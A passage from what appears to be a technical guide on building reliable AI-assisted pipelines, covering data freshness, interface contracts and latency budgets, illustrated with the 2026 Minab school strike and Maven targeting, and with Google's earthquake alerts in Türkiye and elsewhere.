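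*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, summarises a Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones. The memorandum requires officials to treat a delay in approval as an operational risk, give written reasons for any refusal, and generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A weapons-safety review can be reused only for the same system, configuration and use, and not if a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so programmes should work from the latest text.

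The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The memorandum is right that misses do harm and that slow approval can cause them. When a drone is seconds from a barracks, waiting for a person to approve a response may kill people, and a false alarm will often destroy only a drone. The same reasoning favours taking longer over a building that an analyst found in a database, because the building will usually still be there tomorrow, a false alarm may kill a family, and an extra hour of checking does little harm. The argument for speed in missile defence does not apply to such a target. Most of the recommendations that Maven's promoters count per hour seem closer to this second case, although the public record does not break them down.

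A treaty is unlikely to settle soon whether a person must verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Adevărul reports that at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft rule that would have required this check. For now, each armed force that wants the check has to write it into its own requirements.

The flood agency has an easier choice. Its forecast gives up to 120 hours of warning and the payments take at most 36, leaving up to 84 hours for a person to review the evidence. Requiring approval before each payment has almost no drawback when somebody is on duty. For weekends when nobody is, the agency could let the software pay if nobody responds within 24 hours, because in this district an unnecessary payment costs at most $100,000 and a missed flood costs $500,000. Under MIL-STD-882E, that exception alone would move the software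 into a category that requires the most thorough testing.

Before paying for that testing, the agency should apply a simpler rule to data from past seasons, such as releasing the money whenever the national flood centre predicts that a river will rise well above its danger level. If the simpler rule catches the same floods with no more false alarms, the agency does not need the model.

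## Keeping input data current, consistent and traceable

The rule "release the money when the river will rise well above its danger level" fails if the gauge has stopped reporting, or if it reports in feet and the rule uses metres. A better model wouldn't help, because it would use the same data. A team therefore has to control the data that enter its pipeline as well as the software that processes them.

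### What each record needs

In a relief agency's list of emergency shelters, for example, every entry needs an observation date and an expiry date. The observation date is when somebody last visited the shelter or spoke to someone there. After the expiry date, the software stops treating the entry as current. The date someone last saved the entry can't replace the observation date. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in June in an entry from March, a system that stores only "last modified" will present March's information as June's.

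An entry also needs provenance, a record of where the information came from and who handled it, such as "open, according to the caretaker, by phone at 14:10, entered by the district desk". With provenance, the fusion stage can detect that three reports all repeat one social media post. The agency can also trace an error forwards. If the caretaker was talking about a different building, staff can find every map and bus schedule that used his report.

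Most agencies record the same shelter in several places, perhaps a spreadsheet, a map layer and a dispatcher's tablet. One of these should be the authoritative record, and the others should refresh from it. Suppose a driver types "gate locked, nobody here" into a chat channel at 14:00. The chat tool has to attach that message to the shelter's entry, the entry's status has to change to "disputed", and every tool that offers the shelter to dispatchers has to show the change within minutes. A named person then has to phone the caretaker to find out whether the shelter is open. If any of these steps is missed, a dispatcher could send the 15:00 bus to a shelter that the driver reported locked an hour earlier.

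Shared identifiers let software attach an observation to the right entry. Names alone can be ambiguous, since "St Mary's" may be a school, a clinic and a church on the same street. Building outlines that sit a few metres off the imagery can also put a correct observation on the wrong house. When a site splits in two, the old identifier should expire and each part should get a new one, with the part's use marked "unknown" until someone checks it. Fields for measurements should also include the unit, because a high-wheeled truck can usually cross 1.5 feet of still water but not 1.5 metres.

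### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while it was in session. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). But Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

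Satellite images show that the site had changed long before the strike. In 2013 the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, which Reuters describes in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that the strike also hit a clinic and other nearby buildings, and three independent experts confirmed its analysis. NPR concluded that the school was probably hit as part of a precision attack on the military complex next door.

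UN investigators attributed the strike to the United States and found that the country "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, as Article 57 requires. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March from press reports. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Israel denies conducting or vetting the strike.

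How the school got on a target list is much less certain. Almost every detail comes from anonymous officials, mainly through Bloomberg and CNN. Straight Arrow News, Aydogan (2026) and Common Dreams all retell the same CNN report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The officials' account starts in 2019, when an analyst noticed changes at the site, which the military had classified as an IRGC naval facility, and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the tool was not linked to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years but did not update the database.

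In February 2026 planners needed many targets quickly. Analysts could not refresh every record in time, and they reportedly began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. It came from an old targeting database, MIDB, and from MARS, the AI-powered platform that will eventually replace it. Three of CNN's sources said the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

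*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Bloomberg reporting carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing a target list had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

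No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The Biden administration had built up teams for this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, estimating who would be there and proposing less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg he cut staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. The review had become routine but was never mandatory, and the officials said planners had also decided not to involve the remaining staff.

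A Palantir spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor ...", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir nevertheless added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The account doesn't include the number of anomalies caught or errors missed.

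### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its report on the Iranian school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. A formal inquiry followed, and officials expected it to take months, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, and the command has held them since. In October, advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not be released until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

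The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* shows that negotiators were still working on the bill in early December. The House wording is weak because the 30 days would not start until the investigation ends, and the Pentagon maintains that it is still going on.

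The lessons have been slow to reach the people who need them. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that nobody had ordered such a review for this strike by early July. His sources added that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the agency's review. Even if that is right, an organisation that finds one bad record needs to search at once for others with the same fault, without waiting to decide who was to blame.

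### Which safeguard would have broken the chain

The competing explanations for Minab are bad data, bad software, haste and too few staff, and each problem would need a different repair. If the officials' account is right, would any of these repairs have kept the school off the list?

Linking the analyst's tool to the targeting database, the obvious fix, might not have been enough, because later reviewers looked at the building and left the entry unchanged. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If each review reset a "last checked" date, the reviews made an outdated entry look more reliable. For the link to work, the analyst's remark would have had to mark the entry as disputed and keep it off target lists until someone resolved the dispute using a recent image. Kaine asked what formal procedures exist for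 reporting such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards.

The entry may also have been partly true, because the site's use had changed but perhaps not its owner. Reuters found that the school was one of 59 in a network affiliated with the IRGC, so an analyst who checked only who was behind the site could have confirmed the old classification. Accounts also differ on what the database called the building. Bloomberg's sources describe a naval facility, while people familiar with the operation said it was categorised as a factory, possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot, according to a summary by Newser. If it was listed as a factory, the entry's identifier was wrong as well as its date.

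There is no public evidence that a model mistook the school for a military building. Former officials and others told Semafor that people made mistakes all along the targeting chain and that AI was not to blame, according to another Newser summary. Bloomberg's sources instead blame too much reliance on the AI in Maven. These accounts are compatible, because the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. But adding the check might not have saved the school. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and set them aside, and they could have done the same with one from Maven. Neither newsroom says whether the database warnings appeared in Maven. If they did not, some staff may have taken their absence as a sign that the data were current.

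Haste explains why commanders set the warnings aside and why analysts left fixed sites unverified, but not why the entry was wrong. The fence was there by 2016, when nobody was in a hurry. The time Maven saved had partly gone to working out how targets fitted the aims of the operation, so restoring it would not necessarily have led anyone to ask what the building was used for.

A civilian-harm team would have asked that question, and it might have found the school's website. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether such checks would have raised questions about the site. Even on the old team of ten, each person would have had 100 targets to check for the first day. At an hour per target, that is more than twelve working days, so the team would have had to start weeks earlier or choose which targets to check. An entry that read "naval facility" would not have been an obvious choice.

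The safeguard most likely to have worked is a block on targeting any building until someone had confirmed its current use from a recent image. It would not have depended on anyone finding the analyst's remark or on Maven detecting anything. If each check took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 25 analysts. They might still have missed the school, as earlier reviewers apparently did, and Semafor's sources describe the changes in the imagery as subtle. But a football pitch and playground markings are hard to miss for someone trying to work out what a building is for.

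Such a block must also be hard to remove. If one click can release the whole list, a commander in a hurry will treat the block as another warning. The software should require a named officer to override the block for each target separately and give a written reason.

### A freshness rule

How old is too old depends on how fast the thing described can change. Let *r* be the chance that it changes in one period (an hour, a day or a year) and *n* the number of periods since someone last observed it. If *r* stays constant, the chance that the record is now wrong is

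*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If 2 percent of military buildings changed their use each year (an invented figure), a ten-year-old record of a building's use would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, chance of being wrong. The building's recorded coordinates would almost certainly still be right. Refreshing records of mobile sites first is sensible if the worry is that a target has moved, but the use of a fixed site can also change.

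The cost-loss rule then determines whether an old record should block action. If the delay from checking would do harm *D*, and acting on a wrong record would do harm *H*, the pipeline should stop and check when *p*, the probability that the record is wrong, is greater than *D* / *H*. Otherwise, or when nobody can make the check in time, a warning is enough.

If a bus full of evacuees arrives at a closed shelter, the passengers lose two hours. A call to the shelter takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, so the dispatcher should call first when the chance that it has closed exceeds 0.1 / 2, or 5 percent. For an ambulance, the limit is 2.5 percent, because arriving at a hospital that has lost power delays the patient by 40 minutes and a radio call takes one minute. The other tolerances in the table and all the rates of change are invented figures for a region in the middle of a storm.

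| Record | Chance that it changes | Tolerated chance of error | Age limit | Past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter's address | 0.5% a year | 5% | 10 years | Warn |
| Shelter's phone number | 10% a year | 5% | 6 months | Warn |
| Shelter is open | 4% a day | 5% | 30 hours | Block until someone there confirms |
| Shelter has room for a busload | 10% an hour | 5% | 30 minutes | Block until the shelter reserves the places |
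| Hospital has power and takes emergencies | 5% a day | 2.5% | 12 hours | Block until the hospital answers the radio |
| Road is passable | 2% an hour | 1% | 30 minutes | Block until a driver or the police confirm |

The road data has the lowest tolerance for error because everyone on the bus could drown if a record is wrong. If a phone number is wrong, the dispatcher loses a minute and tries the radio.

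The same record can trigger a block in the morning and only a warning in the afternoon. Suppose the phones fail and the only way to check the shelter is to send a volunteer on a motorcycle, which takes an hour. The threshold then rises to 1 / 2, or 50 percent, and a record of an open shelter would have to be about 17 days old to reach it. The dispatcher should send the bus, tell the driver how old the information is and name a second shelter.

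For a strike on a building, *D* is usually small and *H* may be a classroom of children. If commanders tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the use of the building had changed, the invented rate of 2 percent a year would give an age limit of about two days. But a missile launcher about to fire may leave time only for a warning.

An agency can estimate its own rates of change. If it calls 200 shelters that were open yesterday and 8 have closed, the rate is 4 percent a day. The rate will jump after an aftershock or a burst levee, so the agency should then immediately expire every "open" entry in the district, whatever its age.

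Expiry dates do not help with places that were never listed. The clinic beside the school in Minab was a later addition, so even a correctly dated record of the original compound could have left it out. A list therefore needs an observation date for each area as well as for each entry, to show when someone last searched the area for new shelters and hospitals.

### Interface contracts

Somebody has to enforce these limits, and at Minab some staff seem to have believed the software was enforcing them. An interface contract is a written agreement between the teams that run two connected components. It covers the meaning, unit and maximum age of each field, the checks each side makes, and what happens when a check fails. Part of the contract for the shelter list might look like this:

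| Check | Who makes it, and when | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The entry has an identifier, a source, an observation date and a unit for every number | The shelter register, when someone saves the entry | The register refuses to save it |
| Nobody has disputed the entry | The register, each time it sends the list | It sends the entry marked "do not use" and alerts the district desk |
| The entry is within its age limits | The dispatch software, each time it proposes a destination | It blocks or warns, according to the freshness table |
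| The copy on the tablet matches the register | The tablet, every ten minutes | It shows the age of its copy across the top of the screen |
| Someone has searched the district for new sites this week | The head of the district desk, every Monday | Dispatchers see the district marked "incomplete" |

Each check has one owner, because when two teams share a check, each can reasonably assume that the other has made it. The contract should also list what a component does not check, in words that its users will read. Palantir told reporters that it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. That statement would have been more useful if it had appeared on the screen before the war.

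A written contract can still misdescribe what the software does, so the agency should test whether the software follows it before the storm season. A tester adds an entry for a shelter that closed two years ago, without telling anyone, and sees which component rejects it. If a dispatcher assigns a bus to that shelter, the agency has found the gap before a real storm. Central Command could have run the same test on Maven in an exercise, using a ten-year-old target record.

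## Setting and meeting a time budget

A time budget is the total latency a pipeline is allowed, divided among its stages. Phoning a shelter before sending a bus makes sense because the passengers can wait six minutes, but some pipelines have less time than that for all their stages combined. Designers need to know who or what set the total before they divide it.

### Imposed and chosen deadlines

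Physics or an opponent sets some deadlines. The damaging waves of an earthquake travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so they reach a town 100 kilometres from the source in about 29 seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres per second arrives one minute after radar first detects it 3 kilometres away.

People set other deadlines themselves. A donor wants a list of recipient families by Friday because its board meets on Monday, or a commander wants 1,000 targets ready for the first day of a war. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether anybody could grant an extension. The donor could move its meeting. The United States and Israel chose the day their war with Iran would begin, so the rush to prepare the target list was also a choice. A planner might justify striking Iran's missile launchers all at once because they would have scattered during a staged attack, but that reason doesn't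 apply to fixed buildings.

Speed matters most when each minute of delay adds harm, as it does for people trapped under rubble. It also matters because information goes out of date. A route that reaches the driver three hours after it was planned may already be blocked.

Taking time to check a model's output can still get help to people sooner. Suppose a model picks out rooftops with stranded families, a helicopter loses 40 minutes on each wrong roof, and a person needs two minutes to check the picture. If 20 percent of the model's roofs are wrong, the crew loses an average of 8 minutes per trip (0.2 × 40). If the check cuts the error rate to 5 percent, the average loss falls to 4 minutes, including the check. If the model is wrong only 4 percent of the time, the check would take two minutes and save at most 1.6, so the crew should skip it.

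In a war, each side may shorten its deadlines because the other did, leaving both with less checking and no advantage. One commander can't stop this, but can avoid shortening the deadlines for decisions that would be just as good if made a day later.

Faster software could also give people more time to think, which may be the best argument for systems like Maven. But this only works if someone sets the saved time aside for review. Otherwise the organisation will probably use it to process more cases.

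### Dividing the total

A time budget is easiest to set by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a flash flood takes 30 minutes to travel from a river gauge to a campsite, and the campers need 12 minutes to walk to high ground. The pipeline then has 18 minutes to warn them.

| Stage | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 min | The gauge reports every five minutes, and the water may rise just after a report |
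| Transmission | 1 min | The radio may have to repeat a message |
| Queueing | 1 min | Other gauges on the river report at the same moment |
| Inference | 1 min | A model estimates how high the water will get at the campsite |
| Review | 5 min | The duty officer looks at a river camera and decides |
| Action | 2 min | The officer sets off the siren, or phones the warden if it fails |
| Reserve | 3 min | Something else goes wrong |

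Halving the inference limit would save 30 seconds, while a gauge that reported every minute would save four minutes, probably with less work. Teams that build models tend to look for savings in the model, so it helps to show them the whole table.

Each limit has to cover the slow cases. Suppose a stage takes 1 second for 95 messages out of 100 and 41 seconds for the other five. The average is 3 seconds, but a 3-second budget would be too short for one message in 20. Engineers therefore describe latency with percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 percent of messages finish, and the slower ones make up the tail.

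Rare delays also add up across stages. If six independent stages each meet their time limit 99 percent of the time, only about 94 percent of messages (0.99⁶) will meet all six limits. For 99 percent of messages to meet all six, each stage would have to meet its own limit about 99.83 percent of the time, or overrun about once in 600 messages. Some messages that overrun a limit will still arrive on time, because the reserve and unused time from other stages can cover small overruns.

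Waiting for several inputs makes the problem worse. If a flood map waits for 20 gauges, and each reports on time 99 percent of the time, at least one will be late for 18 percent of the maps. It is usually better to draw the map at the deadline and mark the missing gauges on it.

Delays in different stages of a pipeline are rarely independent. In a flood-warning system, the storm that raises the river also weakens the radio link, crowds the server and keeps the duty officer on the phone, so the delays occur together on the night of the flood. A year of dry-weather measurements will miss them and show an excellent 99th percentile. Many monitoring tools also leave out messages that never arrive, because they have no latency to record, so the average can improve as the link gets worse. A team should count every lost message as late and measure the total time from gauge to siren using synchronised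 clocks.

### Why the same model takes different times

A typical image classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size, so its running time should be constant. When the running time does vary, the cause is mostly the equipment around the classifier.

*Batching.* A graphics processor can handle 16 pictures in little more time than one, so the server may wait until it has 16. If four pictures arrive per second, the first one waits 3.75 seconds for the other 15. If one arrives every ten seconds, the first waits two and a half minutes, so the wait is longest when pictures arrive slowly. The team should cap the wait and let urgent pictures go through alone.

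*Shared processors.* Another job on the same machine can delay the model. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and random job lengths, jobs that average one second wait about one second on average if the processor is busy half the time, and nine seconds if it is busy 90 percent of the time. Queues for human reviewers grow in much the same way. A model that nobody has used for a while may also have to load from disk first.

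Many processors automatically slow down when they get too hot, which matters most for computers in the field. A drone's computer that passes a five-minute test in an air-conditioned laboratory may run much slower after an hour in the sun.

A language model's response time also depends on the length of its answer, because it produces the answer piece by piece, in units called tokens that are often shorter than a word. At 50 tokens per second, a 100-token answer takes 2 seconds and a 1,500-token answer takes 30. Models that write out their reasoning first can take much longer on hard cases, which are often the urgent ones. A cap on the number of tokens limits the time, but it may shorten "the bridge is open to foot traffic only" to "the bridge is open". The software should therefore ask for a short answer in a fixed form and reject incomplete answers.

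The first remedy is to measure the worst case, on hot hardware, with the largest inputs and heaviest load that the operating conditions include. Rare delays take many runs to find. If a stage never overruns in 3,000 independent runs, the team can be about 95 percent confident that it overruns in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, as long as real conditions resemble the test.

Reserved hardware removes most of the competition for the processor. But a machine that sits idle until there is a flood looks wasteful in a report of average usage, so someone has to defend it in the budget every year.

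A smaller model may also do better than a larger one under a deadline. Suppose a large model is right 95 percent of the time but late for 10 percent of messages, while a small one is right 92 percent of the time and late for 0.1 percent. If late answers are useless and lateness is unrelated to correctness, the large model gives a correct answer on time for 85.5 percent of messages and the small one for 91.9 percent.

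Some designs avoid this choice by giving a rough answer early and improving it while time remains. For example, the small model can answer first and the large one can correct it. This only works if the next stage can use the correction. A map on a screen is easy to update, but a siren warning is hard to correct once people have gone uphill.

Finally, a pipeline should discard results that arrive too late to use. If results expire after 30 seconds and the server has a 40-second backlog, the server runs at full capacity but produces nothing useful. If each job carries an expiry time, the server can catch up by dropping expired jobs before running them. Each dropped job should trigger an alert or a fallback state, because an officer may read a missing flood estimate as a forecast of dry weather.

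### A budget for an earthquake warning

An earthquake sends out a weak fast wave, the P-wave, and a slower one that does most of the damage, the S-wave. Instruments near the source detect the first, and a warning can travel over the network faster than the second travels through rock. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, express the result as

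*t*(warning) = *t*(S-wave arrives) − *t*(alert issued) − *t*(delivery).

This budget, for a town 100 kilometres away, uses a P-wave speed of 6 kilometres per second, an S-wave speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, and a median of 9 seconds for a person to drop, take cover and hold on. The other figures are invented.

| Stage | Typical phone | Slow phone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the P-wave reaches the fourth station, 20 km from the source | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |
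| Transmission to the server | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Queueing | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Inference: location and magnitude | 1 s | 1 s |
| Review | none | none |
| Delivery of the alert | 5 s | 15 s |
| Action: people take cover | 9 s | 9 s |
| Total | 19 s | 29 s |
| The S-wave arrives after | 28.6 s | 28.6 s |

Someone with a typical phone has almost ten seconds to spare, but someone with a slow one is still getting under the table when the shaking starts. Nine seconds is the median time, so half of people need longer.

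With typical delivery, everyone more than 66.5 kilometres from the source (19 seconds × 3.5 kilometres per second) has time to take cover. Each second saved anywhere in the chain moves that boundary 3.5 kilometres inwards. With 100 people per square kilometre, the first second saved would give about 140,000 more people enough time.

Nobody could review an alert within the time budget, so people have to exercise their judgement beforehand, when they set the alert threshold and test it on past earthquakes.

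Marcou and colleagues tested such a chain on recordings of the magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 earthquakes that struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023. They used EPIC, an algorithm from the US warning system ShakeAlert, which issues an alert once at least four stations have detected the P-wave and the data pass its quality checks. The alert took 4.6 seconds for the first earthquake, which began among closely spaced stations, and 10.4 seconds for the second, where stations were sparse. Most of that difference was the time the wave took to reach enough stations, which a faster computer would not have shortened.

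The researchers estimated delivery times from the records of MyShake, an app that passes ShakeAlert's warnings to phones on the US West Coast. The delay usually grew with the number of phones, and some alerts took much longer than most. Without delivery delays, every alert sent in the simulation of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake arrived in time. The magnitude 7.5 simulation included the delays, and about 30 percent of alerts to people who experienced the most severe shaking arrived after the S-wave.

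An alert that arrives after the S-wave can still help. In a large earthquake the fault keeps breaking for many seconds, and the strongest shaking may come well after the S-wave arrives. At one station in Antakya, the simulated alert for the first earthquake arrived 25 seconds before the S-wave and 64 seconds before the peak shaking. An expiry time set at the arrival of the S-wave would discard some useful warnings.

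### Google's alerts in Türkiye, February 2023

One real system, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, was running in Türkiye that day. When a phone that is lying still registers a P-wave, it sends a signal and a rough location to a server, which combines the signals from many phones (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). At the time, the system had two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" was an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action" filled the screen and sounded an alarm even on a silenced phone.

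The system estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 after 7.1 seconds, and its estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The actual magnitude was 7.8, which releases roughly 90,000 times as much energy as 4.5. Google sent 469 Take Action alerts and about half a million quieter alerts, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. The earthquake struck before dawn, when many people were asleep, and only the louder Take Action alert would have woken them. For the second earthquake, the estimate reached 6.3, and 8,158 phones got the Take Action alert.

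The first alert took only seven seconds, so it would have counted as a success on a chart of response times. But *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) points out that the warning for a large earthquake has to go out while the earthquake is still growing. This one eventually broke more than 300 kilometres of fault.

That explains part of the error. But EPIC, which uses data from seismic stations, estimated the same earthquake's magnitude at 5.6 after 4.6 seconds and 6.7 after 12.6 seconds, so a better early estimate was possible, at least with dedicated instruments. Phones could do better too. Finazzi and colleagues found that Earthquake Network, another smartphone system, gave up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking.

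Neowin describes three fixes that Google made afterwards. The algorithm had tracked each earthquake for only 10 seconds, and Google extended this to 30. Some phones gave noisy signals and triggered late, so the system now selects phones more carefully. Google also stopped Be Aware alerts from making phones vibrate, because the vibration interfered with measuring ground movement. Other pipelines' outputs may also disturb their own sensors.

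Google then simulated the first earthquake again with the revised algorithm. The estimated magnitude was 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and 7.4 after 24 seconds. The system generated 10 million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

The first estimate barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.6. Nearly all the improvement came from continuing to measure and sending new alerts as the estimate grew. By 24 seconds the S-wave has travelled 84 kilometres, so waiting for the better estimate before alerting anyone would have been too late for everybody within that distance. A system that stopped at the first estimate would have failed nearly everybody beyond it, as the real one did. Sending an early alert to a small area, followed by wider ones, avoids having to choose between speed and a better estimate.

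Simulating the earthquake that exposed the flaw is a weak test, because the engineers already knew which earthquake they had to get right. The 10 million figure is also a count of alerts, and nobody knows how many of the recipients could have left a building that was about to collapse or taken shelter inside it.

A lower alert threshold also helps when early estimates are too small. Magnitude describes the whole earthquake, while intensity describes the shaking at one place, on a scale from 1 to 12. In simulations by Marcou and colleagues, EPIC's magnitude estimate for the first earthquake never exceeded 6.7. With an alert threshold of intensity 3 or 4, nearly everyone who experienced intensity 7 or more still got an alert. With a threshold of 5, 52 percent of the people at intensity 7 got no alert, and nor did anyone in Antakya, where the intensity exceeded 9. But a low threshold also causes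 frequent alerts for small earthquakes that many recipients don't feel, and people may start to ignore the alerts.

Press accounts disagree about where Google disclosed this. The BBC attributes the explanation to a 2025 article by Google's researchers in *Science*, "Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones", while 9to5Google wrote that the article does not address the failure. The BBC's version is more convincing because it quotes the researchers' phrase "limitations to the detection algorithms". Google's blog post about the article doesn't mention the failure, and a reader could easily have missed the details if they are in the article's supplement. In 2023, Google had told the BBC that the system "performed well". Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, criticised the company for taking more than two years to explain the failure.

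### How the system performs now

Stogaitis reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. That is a real improvement for ordinary earthquakes, but we can infer little from the median about rare large ones, because an error of 3.3 in one earthquake hardly changes a median taken over thousands.

The best-studied recent case is a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake after 5.31 seconds. The server drew the first alert area at about 7 seconds and enlarged it at 14 seconds as its estimate grew, which it had failed to do in 2023. Google's evaluation reports that the system alerted over 16 million users with a precision of 99 percent, although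 an earlier Google blog post reported over 11 million alerts.

People who felt weak shaking needed warnings least but got the longest ones, with a median of 56 seconds and a maximum of 150. People who felt moderate to strong shaking got between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning, according to Google's blog post. A programme that reports its average warning time should therefore break it down by the strength of the shaking.

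Recipients report less consistent timing than the server's log shows. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Google employees, analysed 511 posts on X about the alerts. In the 78 posts that made the timing clear, 55 percent of users got the alert before the shaking, 9 percent during it and 36 percent afterwards. People who post may not be typical, but Google's survey of 1.5 million recipients, covering many earthquakes, also found many late alerts, with 36 percent arriving before the shaking, 28 percent during it and 23 percent after. Wang and colleagues also found that users judged an alert's accuracy largely by whether it came in time.

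Time is also lost at the action stage. Neowin reports that 28 percent of people who got a Take Action alert dropped, covered and held on. That share is higher than in earlier surveys of other systems, but most recipients did something else. In Istanbul at least 359 people were injured, mainly through panic, so an alert also has to tell people what to do.

A harder test came on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela, which has no national warning system. Phones registered the first waves after 3 seconds, the system sent its first alerts 6 seconds later, and within 21 seconds alerts had reached more than 11.4 million people, according to Al Jadeed's *قبل أن تهتز الأرض.. هواتف أنذرت الملايين*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The figures appear to come from Google, which says the warnings came between seconds and two minutes ahead of the shaking, according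 to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). Screenshots from phones about 340 kilometres away, published in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026), show an estimated magnitude of only 6.2. Early estimates can evidently still be a full magnitude unit too low, but this time the alert reached people far from the source anyway.

False alarms seem to be rare. VnExpress' *How your phone could warn you seconds before an earthquake hits* reports three among more than 1,300 events. One was probably the February 2025 false alert in Brazil, for which Google apologised, according to The Star's *How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake* (2026).

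In October 2026, Google extended Android's earthquake alert system from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, including Panama and Guatemala (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*). The system now has a middle level of alert, "Be Ready", and Google warns that it may miss an earthquake or that alerts may arrive after the shaking has begun (Digital Trends, *Google is bringing Android earthquake alerts to more than 200 regions*).

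An emergency office in one of the new countries shouldn't assume it will get Istanbul's response time. In two earthquakes in November 2023, the first alert took 15.6 seconds in Nepal and 18.3 seconds in the Philippines, compared with 8 seconds near Istanbul in 2025. In 18.3 seconds, the S-wave travels 64 kilometres. Until the office has measured the delay in its own region, it should plan for towns near a fault to get no warning, and teach people there to take cover when they feel the first tremor.

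## Working over slow and interrupted communication links

A drone survey of one storm-damaged town can fill many gigabytes, and the storm has often damaged the phone network too. An agency can send the pictures to a distant computer that runs the model, run the model beside the drone crew, or split the work between the two. With this much data, where the model runs usually affects the total delay far more than how fast it runs.

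### What a link can carry

After Hurricane Debby in August 2024, one drone flight over Branford, Florida, produced 14.1 GB of pictures covering 222 buildings. Sending the pictures at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) would take a little over three hours. A list of damage labels for the same buildings, at 200 bytes per building, is 44,400 bytes and would take 0.04 seconds at that speed. Even a satellite phone link at 2,400 bits per second would carry the list in two and a half minutes.

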